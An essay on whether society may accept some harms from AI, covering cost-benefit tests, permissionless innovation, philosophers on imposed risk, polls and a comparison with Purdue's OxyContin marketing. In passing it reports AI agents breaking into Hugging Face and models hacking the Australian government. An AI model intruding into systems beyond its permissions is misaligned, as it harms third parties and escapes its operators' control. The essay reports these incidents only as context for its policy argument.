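HSE treats large accidents separately. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. California's SB 53 uses a similar death threshold for a single incident, but it sets no maximum probability. A probability limit would be difficult to apply to AI. HSE based its figure on a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warns that the figure may not be suitable even for dam failures.

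HSE also admits that its limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite", because most industries do far better and public concern often matters more. After four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license commercial providers of adventure activities for the young, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE takes this as evidence that the public expects a very high standard of care from such organisations, though an economist might call the licensing a mistake.

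### Winners who could pay but need not

A product can pass the cost-benefit test and still make some people much worse off. Economists also have a stricter standard. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any large policy meets this standard, and in 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker one. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay the compensation.

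In the version of the example where 10 million people each run a risk of 1 in 50,000, each would accept the risk for $260 at $13 million per statistical life, or $2.6 billion in all. The winners could pay this out of their $5 billion and keep $2.4 billion. If they do, everybody can expect to gain when they take the risk. If they keep the whole $5 billion, the product still passes the test. The test therefore does not determine who bears the loss, which is most of what the people at risk would want to know.

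Even the $260 is payment for a risk, not a death. Nobody can compensate the 200 people who die, and few of them would have sold their lives for $13 million if they had known they would be the ones to die. The method also measures losses by what people would pay or accept, as Keating explains, and poor people can pay less than rich people to avoid the same danger. American agencies generally use a single value for every life, which removes some of that bias.

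Coleman traces the gap to the way Calabresi framed his subject. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents and their costs, whereas courts had asked whether one person should compensate another for a particular injury. Calabresi also wanted the answer to be fair, but Coleman thinks he never made clear whether fairness was a limit on the pursuit of lower costs or just another goal to balance against them.

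Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test reasonably reply that a government makes thousands of decisions, and if the gains from each exceed the losses, most people will gain overall, even though they lose from some decisions. Taxes and benefits can help the rest. This argument is most convincing when different people lose each time. It is less convincing if the same elderly people keep losing their savings to AI-assisted swindlers while the gains go mainly to software companies and their customers. Even a fair spread of losses wouldn't settle whether anyone may put others at risk without their consent.

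### Why a company buys too little safety

A company deciding whether to buy the first safeguard will compare its cost with what the deaths would cost the company. If the victims are outsiders and the company pays them nothing, it saves $300 million by leaving out the safeguard. Society loses $1.3 billion, but that loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Decent managers might install the safeguard anyway, but a less scrupulous competitor could then undercut them.

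More generally, if the company expects to bear a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation, it has a financial reason to install the first safeguard only when *s* × $1.3 billion is more than $300 million, which means *s* must be more than about 23%. The second safeguard needs a share of at least 77%, because it costs more and prevents less harm. A company that expects to pay for half the harm it causes will therefore install the first safeguard but not the second, although society would gain from both.

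The problem is smaller when victims are the buyers. A 1977 article in *Regulation*, now the Cato Institute's magazine, argued that people take risks up to the point where the extra benefit equals the extra expected cost of accidents. A customer who knows that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to make it safer. But the article assumed that people judge their risks accurately, and few buyers of an AI agent can do that. The argument also does not cover third parties such as Hugging Face, which had not bought the agents that broke into it.

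A rule that requires the safeguards would correct only part of this. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that an injurer who takes proper care but does not pay for the remaining accidents will still do too much of the risky activity. Suppose one use of the product is worth $10 more to a customer than it costs to provide, but carries $13 of expected harm to other people even with the safeguards. The company will sell it, and society will lose $3. If the company had to pay for the harm, it would raise the price and the customer would go without. Liability can therefore prevent some of the harm that would remain under safety standards alone.

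### The case for permissionless innovation

A supporter of light-touch regulation can accept all of this and still doubt that regulators will improve matters. The best-known version of that argument is *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014), written while Thierer was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Permissionless innovation means that people may try new technologies and business models by default, and that society deals with problems if they appear. Thierer argues that anyone who wants to restrict an innovation in advance must make a "compelling case" that it will do serious harm.

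His first reason is that real regulators, unlike the one in the invented example, seldom know what a safeguard will cost or how many deaths it will prevent before the product is in use. Often the company doesn't know either. Thierer argues that people learn a technology's uses and flaws through trial and error, and that they usually adapt with new habits, norms and technical fixes that no official planned.

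Rules also outlast the reasons for them. Econlib (2014), an economics website, paraphrased Thierer as saying that technology changes exponentially while regulation changes incrementally, so a rule written for one product will probably be wrong for the next. Nuclear power provides better evidence of this than AI, because its rules are decades old. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) concludes that the nuclear industry and its regulators had drifted towards "excessive caution" in applying HSE's framework. Regulators aimed to keep the public's yearly dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts, less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts the average person in Britain receives from all sources. The government says this led to expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

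The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026 to drop its fifty-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that the standard was a fair idea but in practice had forced companies into ever stricter measures (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026).

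Officials have personal reasons to be too strict. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report that prompted the British reforms, Fingleton (2025) argues that regulators avoid risk because the system punishes them for failures, and he thinks this is true in other sectors too. An official who approves a dangerous reactor may lose their career, while few people will trace a high electricity bill to an official who delayed a safe reactor.

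Thierer's point about forgone benefits draws on Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who contrasted the effects of a policy that people see with those they do not. The usual illustration is a medicine that reaches patients years late, but Thierer's main example is the early internet. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit or politics over ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". Until the network opened to business around 1990, hardly anyone could have listed what the ban was preventing, because online shops and search engines did not yet exist. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, applies the same reasoning to AI and raises the concern that people will underrate the improvements it can bring.

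Without any safeguard, the invented product gives society a net benefit of $200 million a month. An approval process that ensures the first safeguard but delays the product by five months therefore costs society $1 billion. Since the safeguard is worth $1 billion a year, the product must then stay on the market for a year before society breaks even. The delay would be worthwhile for an aircraft, which flies for decades, but it might not be for an AI model that its maker replaces within months, unless the safeguard carries over to the next model.

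### Objections to the default

Each rule needs its own calculation of benefits and harms, because the delay argument is strong against slow approval but weak against rules that add no delay. A company can install many safeguards while it is building a product, and it can report accidents without waiting for permission.

Thierer's "compelling case" is harder to make than it seems, because somebody has to produce the evidence. An interview on permissionless innovation, published by the New York think tank the Manhattan Institute, argues that innovators should be "innocent until proven guilty" and gives a drug with dangerous side effects as the exception. Yet doctors know about many side effects because the law requires companies to run trials before selling a drug. If regulators may act only on evidence of serious harm, and only testing before release can supply it, then not requiring tests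 will leave some dangerous products on the market until people have been hurt.

Harms can be as hard to see as benefits. Nobody can identify the people whom a delayed medicine would have saved, or those who die of cancer because a factory released slightly too much of some chemical. An honest cost-benefit analysis counts both groups. The early internet also doesn't fit the argument well, because the government built ARPANET for its own purposes and banned commercial traffic as a condition of using it. Lifting that ban was a good decision, but it is little evidence about the value of safety rules for private products.

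The nuclear reformers have not embraced permissionless innovation. The UK government is keeping the legal dose limits and HSE's framework, and plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry. The American proposal also leaves the dose limits unchanged (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). Both governments think regulators pushed doses too far below the limits, but neither proposes to let companies sell reactors first and correct them later. They can also draw on decades of research into what radiation does to people, while AI regulators have no comparable body of research.

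Old rules are hard to change. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that by the end of September, only 10 of the British review's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly, and the clarified definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. These delays are a good example of the problem Thierer describes. But lawmakers can plan for it by giving a rule an expiry date, or by setting a goal and letting companies choose how to reach it.

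Letting companies choose the method also answers part of the argument from ignorance. If a company knows more than its regulator about what a safeguard costs and does, the law can use that knowledge by requiring the company to disclose it, or by making the company pay for harm and letting it choose its own precautions. Thierer relies on existing law, especially the common law that courts develop case by case, to deal with problems as they arise. His default is much weaker without that law, because trial and error improves a product only if the people who can fix the errors have a reason to do so. A company that pays nothing for harm to outsiders may learn a great deal about that harm without changing anything.

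Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. A company can refund the victims of a billing error and correct the software within a week, but it could not repair the harm that way if a model helped someone start an epidemic. Economists who weigh faster growth against even a small chance of human extinction need more than the calculation used for the invented product.

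## Who may impose a risk on whom

Altman's remark drew objections from the left and the right within ten days. The critics said less about whether AI's total benefits exceed its total harms than about two questions that cost-benefit analysis does not answer: who had made the decision and which harms he meant.

### The political replies

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said of OpenAI's Altman in October, "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us," according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026). DeSantis had made a similar objection at an earlier discussion in Tallahassee, where he attacked the idea of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. If the states could not act and Congress did not, he said, major changes would arrive "through effectively corporate decree,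 and you don't get a vote on that". He added that the financial incentives of "just a handful of companies" would determine the outcome, according to the transcript in Gigafact's *Ron DeSantis*.

DeSantis's complaint applies better to a system of voluntary rules than to what Altman said. Altman gave an opinion about what the world should accept, and nobody needs votes to do that. But where the rules are voluntary, a company that decides to release a model also decides which risks other people will run.

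Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, asked in a post which bad things Altman meant. He suggested the loss of tens of millions of jobs, a surveillance state, a mental health crisis among children, a global financial crisis and mass extinction, then called for a pause on advanced AI. The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026) prints the post in full.

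Altman had already ruled out the last of these. But *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) quotes him as ending his list of hacks, misuse and scams with "all the other bad things that will happen". That phrase could cover lost jobs, surveillance or harm to children, so Sanders's question was fair for most of the harms he listed. The vagueness also matters for consent, because people can't meaningfully agree to a harm that nobody has described.

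In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Kate Aronoff (2026), who writes for *The New Republic*, argued that the whole discussion was a mistake because technology executives benefit when the public talks about their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. The events of that week are poor evidence of such a benefit, because DeSantis and Sanders both used the remark to call for restraints on AI. Still, debating whether Altman is callous does not settle which safeguards the law should require.

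Others accuse the executives of distracting the public on purpose. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, described their talk of existential danger as misdirection, and complained that they speak as though they were passive witnesses to a threat that someone else should prevent. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. That is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer Aronoff's point, because sincere warnings can take up just as much attention.

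These replies make or suggest three separate objections to the acceptable-harm argument: the people who will bear the harm never agreed to it, the gains go to some people and the losses to others, and the person who judges the trade worthwhile stands to profit from it.

### Two victims of one scam

Suppose scammers use AI to imitate the voice of a grandchild in trouble, and take $20,000 each from Ruth and Carl. Ruth runs a shop and uses AI every day for her accounts and letters, while Carl is retired and has never used it.

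Neither Ruth nor Carl consented to the risk that harmed them. Ruth accepted a company's terms of service, and she may have accepted the risk that her own chatbot would make a mistake in her accounts. But she did not agree that a stranger could use a different model to rob her.

Ruth gets something from AI, but Carl gets little or nothing, at least directly, so the objection about distribution is much stronger in his case. The objection about consent applies equally to both people. Critics of Altman often treat the two objections as one.

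Unlike in most philosophers' examples of imposed risk, a criminal also stands between the AI company and the victims. That reduces the company's share of the blame, though it need not remove it. Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, denied in another context that the more responsibility one person has, the less remains for others. But OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, so there was no criminal to share the blame.

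### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians, and many economists, hold that large total gains can outweigh a few grave losses. Suppose *n* people each gain *g*, while one person loses *L*. If gains and losses simply add up, the trade is worth making whenever *n* × *g* is greater than *L*. Any gain, however small, can therefore outweigh any loss, however terrible, if enough people receive it. Saving a million people ten cents each would outweigh Ruth's loss five times over.

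Alastair Norcross defended this conclusion in *Comparing Harms* (1997) with an example about speed limits. A lower limit on motorways would save lives, and its main drawback would be longer journeys. Yet most people do not think a government acts wrongly by keeping the current limit. They seem to accept that many small conveniences can outweigh some deaths, even if they dislike hearing the principle stated.

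Altman appeals to the same kind of sum when he forecasts "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. In that sum, Ruth's and Carl's losses count equally because each lost $20,000, even though Ruth uses AI and Carl does not. A careful utilitarian would give Carl's loss more weight if he is poorer, since the money matters more to him. But enough small gains to strangers could still outweigh his loss.

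John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer, because the same person bears the pain and gets the longer life. That reasoning applies less easily when one person bears the pain and another gets the longer life.

### Jones and the World Cup

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has the best-known example against adding up harms and benefits across people. Jones is working in the transmitter room of a television station when equipment falls on his arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes while a great many people are watching. The match will last another hour, and Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits.

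Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it, and each person may object only on his or her own behalf. Viewers therefore can't combine their complaints about missing fifteen minutes of football, and no single viewer's complaint is as strong as Jones's.

If this is right, Altman cannot justify a ruined life merely by citing a huge number of slightly better emails. He could still cite one person who has no doctor and would die unless an AI system spotted their infection, because that person's complaint against withholding AI is stronger than Carl's complaint about his savings. Scanlon's case therefore weakens the defence of AI as a convenience much more than it weakens Hoffman's argument about a medical assistant for people who cannot see a doctor.

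The case also leaves out chance. Everyone knows that Jones is the victim and is already in agony, whereas nobody knew beforehand that the swindlers would call Ruth and Carl. If we must always compare the losses people eventually suffer, very little is permissible. Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that flying would be hard to defend on that view, because planes occasionally crash on people on the ground, some of whom never fly, and their loss is far worse than a passenger's longer journey by train.

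Scanlon answered that avoiding every action with some risk would confine people's lives too much, so others can demand only reasonable precautions. His view helps a company that has taken such precautions, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the dangers that remain.

### Judging by prospects

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick, a philosopher now at Berkeley, proposed comparing what each person could expect at the time of the decision, giving a possible harm less weight the less likely it is.

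In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and only one of two vaccines can be made. The first would save every child, but the virus would leave each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will probably die if doctors choose it. Frick still thinks choosing it is permissible, because it is the better gamble for each child, and parents could choose it for their own child's sake.

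Suppose instead that doctors know which 1,000 children have a gene that makes the second vaccine useless. The expected number of deaths is the same, but those children have no chance of benefiting, and their parents can object that they are being left to die so that others can avoid a limp. Frick thinks the objection succeeds. The argument for the second vaccine when no one knows which children it will fail can also justify roads, since most people gain more from being able to travel than they lose through a small added danger of being hit.

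Invented figures show how the method applies to the scam. Suppose that releasing an AI model gives each user $200 of benefit a year and gives everyone a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of losing $20,000 to swindlers. The expected loss is $10 a year, so Ruth can expect to gain $190. By this method, she has no complaint about the release beforehand, even if she later becomes a victim.

Carl can expect to lose $10 from the release, but Ruth would lose $190 if the company withheld the model, and her complaint would be stronger than his. On these figures, the release is permissible even though Carl gets nothing from it.

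Carl has a better case for a safeguard, such as one that costs each user $8 a year and halves the risk to everyone. Ruth pays $8 and avoids $5 of expected loss, so she is $3 worse off. Carl is $5 better off, so his complaint about leaving the safeguard out is stronger than any user's complaint about paying for it. But if there are ten users for every person like Carl, adding up gains and losses favors leaving it out, because the users together lose $30 and he gains $5. Not everyone will think his gain should take priority. Comparing people one by one is more convincing when the loss is grave.

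The answer also changes if some people face more risk than others. If people like Carl each have a 1 in 50 chance per year of losing $20,000, perhaps because swindlers target the old, their expected loss is $400 a year. That is more than any user gains, so the company could no longer justify the release to them without better protection. An average risk for the whole population would not show this.

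A company might prefer not to find out who is most at risk, since ignorance makes everyone's prospects look similar. Frick partly answers a related problem, in which researchers pick a child by lot for lethal experiments that will save the others. The lottery improves every child's chances beforehand, but after the draw the researchers have to harm a child they can identify. Frick therefore requires each step to be justifiable when people take it. By the same reasoning, if an AI company learns six months after a release that most victims are elderly people living alone, it needs a new justification for carrying on unchanged. This reasoning doesn't cover a company that never looks, and Frick's critics doubt that a decision can become permissible just because someone lacks a fact that was easy to discover.

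### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he notes that this right, taken strictly, would make social life impossible. He allows others to override a person's right if her exposure is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Driving is the simplest example. Drivers put each other in danger, but they all gain from being allowed to drive. The risks can also differ in kind. A person who never drives might accept danger from cars because other people accept danger from the factory where he works.

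Hansson's condition is harder to meet than Frick's. Carl's complaint may be weaker than Ruth's, but Hansson also requires that the arrangement work to Carl's advantage. It might if AI brought him cheaper goods or quicker medical diagnoses, or if his bank refunded victims of fraud. The condition is easier to meet in Ruth's case because she already benefits directly, though she too could object if the company kept most of the gain and did little about scams.

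Sanders has proposed spreading the gains by giving the government a share in AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, called this a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation. Trump himself was considering public stakes in the companies. If the income from such stakes reached people like Carl, it would help to meet Hansson's condition, whatever effect the stakes had on investment.

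The weak point of the condition is the vague word "system". A company can always define the system broadly enough to include something that benefits Carl, such as electricity, modern medicine or economic growth. If the system is defined as narrowly as AI fraud alone, hardly any technology would meet the condition. A sensible definition would probably include only the benefits that depend on taking this particular risk, though people will disagree about which those are.

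### Paying for imposed risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick admitted that a theory of individual rights has trouble with risk, because it is unclear how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance counted, almost everything would be forbidden. He considered allowing some risky actions as long as the people who take them compensate those they harm.

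If compensation were enough, a rich AI company could release whatever it liked and pay the victims. Nozick had two reasons for not relying so heavily on payment. People who expect an assault are afraid even if they know they will be compensated, and those who are never attacked get nothing for their fear. Carl's neighbours, for example, may stop answering the telephone although nobody has robbed them.

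His other reason was that full compensation only puts the victim back where he started. In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller share the gain, and either can refuse. A company that imposes the risk first and pays later keeps the whole gain. If it gives Carl his $20,000 back, he is no better off than before AI existed, and he never had the chance to ask for more.

Nozick would give Ruth and Carl the same claim to compensation, since using AI for one's accounts does not waive the right to keep one's savings. The law would still have to settle who should pay, and whether through courts or a fund. But on Nozick's reasoning, a libertarian who dislikes rules on AI before its release has a strong reason to support compensating the people it later harms.

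The figures below are those of the invented example.

| View | Ruth, who uses AI | Carl, who has never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up all gains and losses | Release is right if total gains are larger | Same answer |
| Scanlon, judging by actual losses | Many small gains cannot outweigh a grave loss, but saving one person's life might | Same answer |
| Frick, judging by prospects | Permissible, since she expects to gain $190 | Permissible at an expected loss of $10, but not at $400 |
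| Hansson | Permissible if the arrangement is fair and leaves her better off | Permissible only if he gets enough in return |
| Nozick | She is owed compensation | He is owed compensation |

None of these views supports banning AI outright. On every view except simple addition, Carl has a complaint that large gains to other people do not cancel by themselves. Even simple addition would require any safeguard that does more good than harm.

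### Voluntary and involuntary risks

People seem to treat a risk differently when they have chosen it. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to measure the difference in a 1969 article in *Science*, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefits for several activities, including flying, hunting and using electricity. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones for about the same benefit.

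By that measure, Carl's exposure to AI scams should meet a very strict standard. Britain's HSE also allows workers a risk of death ten times the limit for the public, partly because workers have some choice and get paid. But Starr inferred what people accept from the risks they already ran. If a family lives beside a polluting factory because it has nowhere else to go, it is doubtful that it has accepted the risk.

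In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and nine other qualities, such as how voluntary the risk was and how well science understood it. The participants thought many existing risks were too high, so what society tolerated was a poor guide to what they found acceptable. They wanted stricter standards for risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar, poorly understood or hard for the exposed person to control.

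Involuntary risks also tend to be uncontrollable, unfairly distributed or able to kill many people at once, and those qualities may be the main reason they alarm people. This makes it hard to tell how much choice matters by itself. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) grouped such qualities into two broad factors, dread and the unknown. Dread was the better predictor of how much people wanted regulation.

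This later research makes Starr's factor of a thousand an unreliable rule for AI. It also makes the public's attitude to AI look less irrational than executives sometimes suggest. People who show "more forgiveness" to a human driver than to a robot, as Porat complained at Davos, may be responding to a loss of control as well as to the number of deaths. This doesn't settle whether they should accept extra deaths for the sake of control.

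### What the polls can show

Recent American polls provide little evidence that the public has accepted Altman's trade. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. In an NBC News poll of registered voters published in March 2026, 57% thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the reverse.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked Americans a question closer to a trade-off. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

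Opinion elsewhere is more favourable. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. 42% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and 32% thought the opposite. People in emerging economies were generally more positive than those in rich countries. Perhaps they have more to gain from cheap expertise, which would fit Hoffman's example of the medical assistant.

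None of these questions distinguishes scams from catastrophe. Someone who tells a pollster that the risks are too high may be thinking of extinction, which Altman also refuses to accept, or of AI's effect on a child's homework. Someone who favours "rules" might want a reporting duty or an aviation-style regulator. People who worry about AI often use it anyway, perhaps because they value it more than they admit or because they can no longer avoid it at work.

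The polls undermine any claim that the public has already agreed to the risk, but a poll is no substitute for consent. Even if 90% of people were willing to run the risk of more scams, their answer would not bind Carl. Nor would a 90% majority against the risk prove that AI does more harm than good.

### A judge in his own cause

James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that nobody may be a judge in his own cause, because self-interest would bias his judgement. OpenAI earns money when it releases a model and bears only part of the harm the model causes. Even if Altman is honest about the balance of good and bad, his position gives him an incentive to be optimistic.

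The same worry applies when a company shows restraint. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. NonZero Newsletter quotes an investor named Gerstner, who said that releasing it "would wreak havoc". The newsletter objects that he was still happy to leave such decisions to whoever runs the company that builds the next dangerous model. Anthropic's caution protected people that time, but a less careful executive could release the next such model.

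Altman used to say that the public should decide. In 2016, according to The New Atlantis, he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. In 2023 he told the Senate that "society as a whole" should help choose the values that guide AI systems. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* predicted that political leaders would more likely impose changes from above while companies gradually built AI into the economy. Ten years after the interview, no such elected board decides what OpenAI may release.

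The White House accord partly addresses the problem by promising outside auditors. But each company hires its own auditor, who checks its safety controls and does not decide how much harm other people should have to accept. California's SB 53 goes a little further by letting state officials with no shares in the company read its assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not let them make decisions about scams.

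Bias is a reason to have someone else check Altman's estimate, and to publish enough evidence for them to do it properly, but it is not evidence that the estimate is wrong. Officials have biases too, including the tendency to avoid blame that Fingleton found among nuclear regulators. DeSantis and Sanders both had an interest in pleasing voters.

### Consent through government

Defenders of the acceptable-harm argument can reply that every technology imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. Nobody asked each resident before introducing railways, cars or electricity. A rule requiring each person's consent would let one person stop a hospital from being built. It would also apply to bans on AI, because people who want AI have not consented to losing it.

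This reply defeats the demand that everyone must agree to a risk. Hansson and Nozick both accept this, so they look for fair exchange or compensation instead of consent. But the reply does not show that a risk needs no justification to the people who bear it. Cars kill people who never agreed to the risk, but drivers carry insurance, and governments set speed limits and inspect brakes.

A second reply is that elected governments can consent for the public. They routinely do this when they approve an airport or a chemical plant, and residents who voted against the government still have to live with the result. Trump, who was elected, chose a voluntary accord. On this view, that answers DeSantis's objection, because Altman did not make the decision alone.

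That reply is good where a government has made a decision, but much of the apparent consent to AI's risks is only the absence of one. In Florida, DeSantis wanted a consumer-protection law for AI, which he called a "bill of rights", but it failed after leaders of the state House argued that the federal government should handle the issue. Inaction is sometimes a choice, as a defender could argue, but here the state House left the decision to Congress, which had not made it.

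Aronoff (2026), in *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*, also doubts that the president was acting as an independent check, because she thinks he and the executives share a sense of "total impunity". Whether or not she is right about that, a government that weighs a risk is different from one that asks companies to police themselves.

Elections also give no say to people in other countries. OpenAI's models hacked the Australian government, and Australians do not vote for the American president or Congress. Their own government can regulate what companies sell in Australia, but it has little power over tests that an American laboratory runs in the United States. Australians could consent through their elected representatives only if the governments reached an agreement. Even a proper vote would not make every distribution fair, because a majority could keep the benefits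 of AI for itself and leave a minority like Carl with the scams.

The remaining reply is that refusing access also harms people. A patient with no doctor could fairly ask what entitles Carl to block an AI medical assistant to protect his savings. Nozick's view partly supports the patient. He thought that a society that forbids people with epilepsy to drive because of the danger to others owes them compensation for the disadvantage, since driving is an ordinary part of life. By the same reasoning, a government that kept a safe and useful medical assistant off the market for a year as a precaution would owe something to the patients who had to wait, perhaps more money for clinics. If it only required the company to add protection against scams, it would owe them much less, because they would still have the assistant.

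## The comparison with addictive painkillers

People in severe pain are also harmed when a cautious government keeps a useful product from them. In the 1990s this was a good argument for prescribing opioids more freely in the United States, where many doctors had left dying patients in pain for fear of addicting them. OxyContin, the painkiller that gained most from the change, later helped start the worst drug epidemic in the country's history. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, could have defended it much as Altman defends AI, by asking the world to accept some bad things in return for pain relief.

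### Who has compared AI companies with Purdue

No prominent critic seems to have answered Altman with this comparison. The fullest version of it appeared six months before his interview, in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026). Hayden A. Miller, a litigation partner at Brown Rudnick, warned AI companies there that the opioid makers had also felt safe. In 2013 the Drug Enforcement Administration, which caps the production of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, approved a record quota of almost 154 million grams, but a few years later it was cutting the quota sharply. The makers had also expected federal law to shield them from claims under state law, and it mostly didn't. Miller thinks AI companies enjoy similar favour in Washington and may rely too much on their legal defences.

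He was predicting lawsuits, which could come even if AI companies have behaved much better than Purdue. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, in *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, is also mainly interested in the remedy. He hopes that courts can tame "Big AI" as they tamed "Big Tobacco and Big Pharma".

Politicians have come close to making the comparison. Deseret News' *Connected or controlled* (2025), a podcast conversation with Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, likened social media companies to tobacco and opioid companies. Weeks later, Cox warned AI companies not to follow the same path as social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Cox announces 'pro-human' AI initiative for Utah*.

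AI is more often compared to tobacco, as in the title of Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a group of academics grant that AI "is not tobacco, of course", but they ask two questions that apply to any such product: do its makers know that it is addictive, and do they use the addiction for commercial advantage? For Purdue, most of the answers are in court records.

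### How Purdue sold OxyContin

OxyContin went on sale in 1996. Doctors had used oxycodone for decades, but the new tablet released it over about twelve hours, so a patient could sleep through the night. It worked well for many people with cancer or serious injuries. But to last that long, each tablet had to hold a large dose, and anyone who crushed it could take the whole dose at once.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a label for OxyContin claiming that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", although Purdue had run no clinical study to test this. Purdue's sales representatives went further and told doctors that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted, according to *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009) by Art Van Zee, a doctor in the coalfields of Virginia.

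Reassuring figures like these often went back to a five-sentence letter that *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed in 1980. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick had searched the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received opioids and found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. Because the records covered hospital patients, they are weak evidence about people who take pills at home for months.

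Purdue more than doubled its sales force, paid large bonuses and gave out coupons for free first prescriptions. Van Zee reports that sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. Much of the growth came from patients without cancer, whose prescriptions rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, although the main trial described on the label had followed 133 patients for two weeks. In 2018, Erin Krebs and colleagues published a year-long trial of 240 people with chronic back pain or arthritis, in which opioids worked no better than other painkillers. The drug's great benefit to some patients had helped justify selling it to many others who gained much less.

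In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin "with the intent to defraud or mislead". It admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers. The affiliate and three executives, who pleaded guilty to lesser charges, paid about $634 million. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three more federal felonies. It had misled the DEA about its efforts to keep the drug off the black market, and it had paid kickbacks to doctors and to a company whose medical-records software encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids.

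The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, denies wrongdoing. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the family from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. A bankruptcy judge approved a replacement worth about $7.4 billion in November 2025. The Sacklers will pay most of the money over fifteen years and give up the company.

### Five states that required extra paperwork

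OxyContin's defenders could point to other causes of the epidemic, such as unemployment, careless doctors and heroin. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), the economists Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell found a way to separate OxyContin's effect from theirs.

When OxyContin arrived, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) made doctors prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms. One copy went to a state agency, so officials could see who was prescribing what. Purdue's market research, later revealed in lawsuits, found that doctors in these states disliked the forms and were reluctant to prescribe OxyContin. The company seems to have marketed the drug less there.

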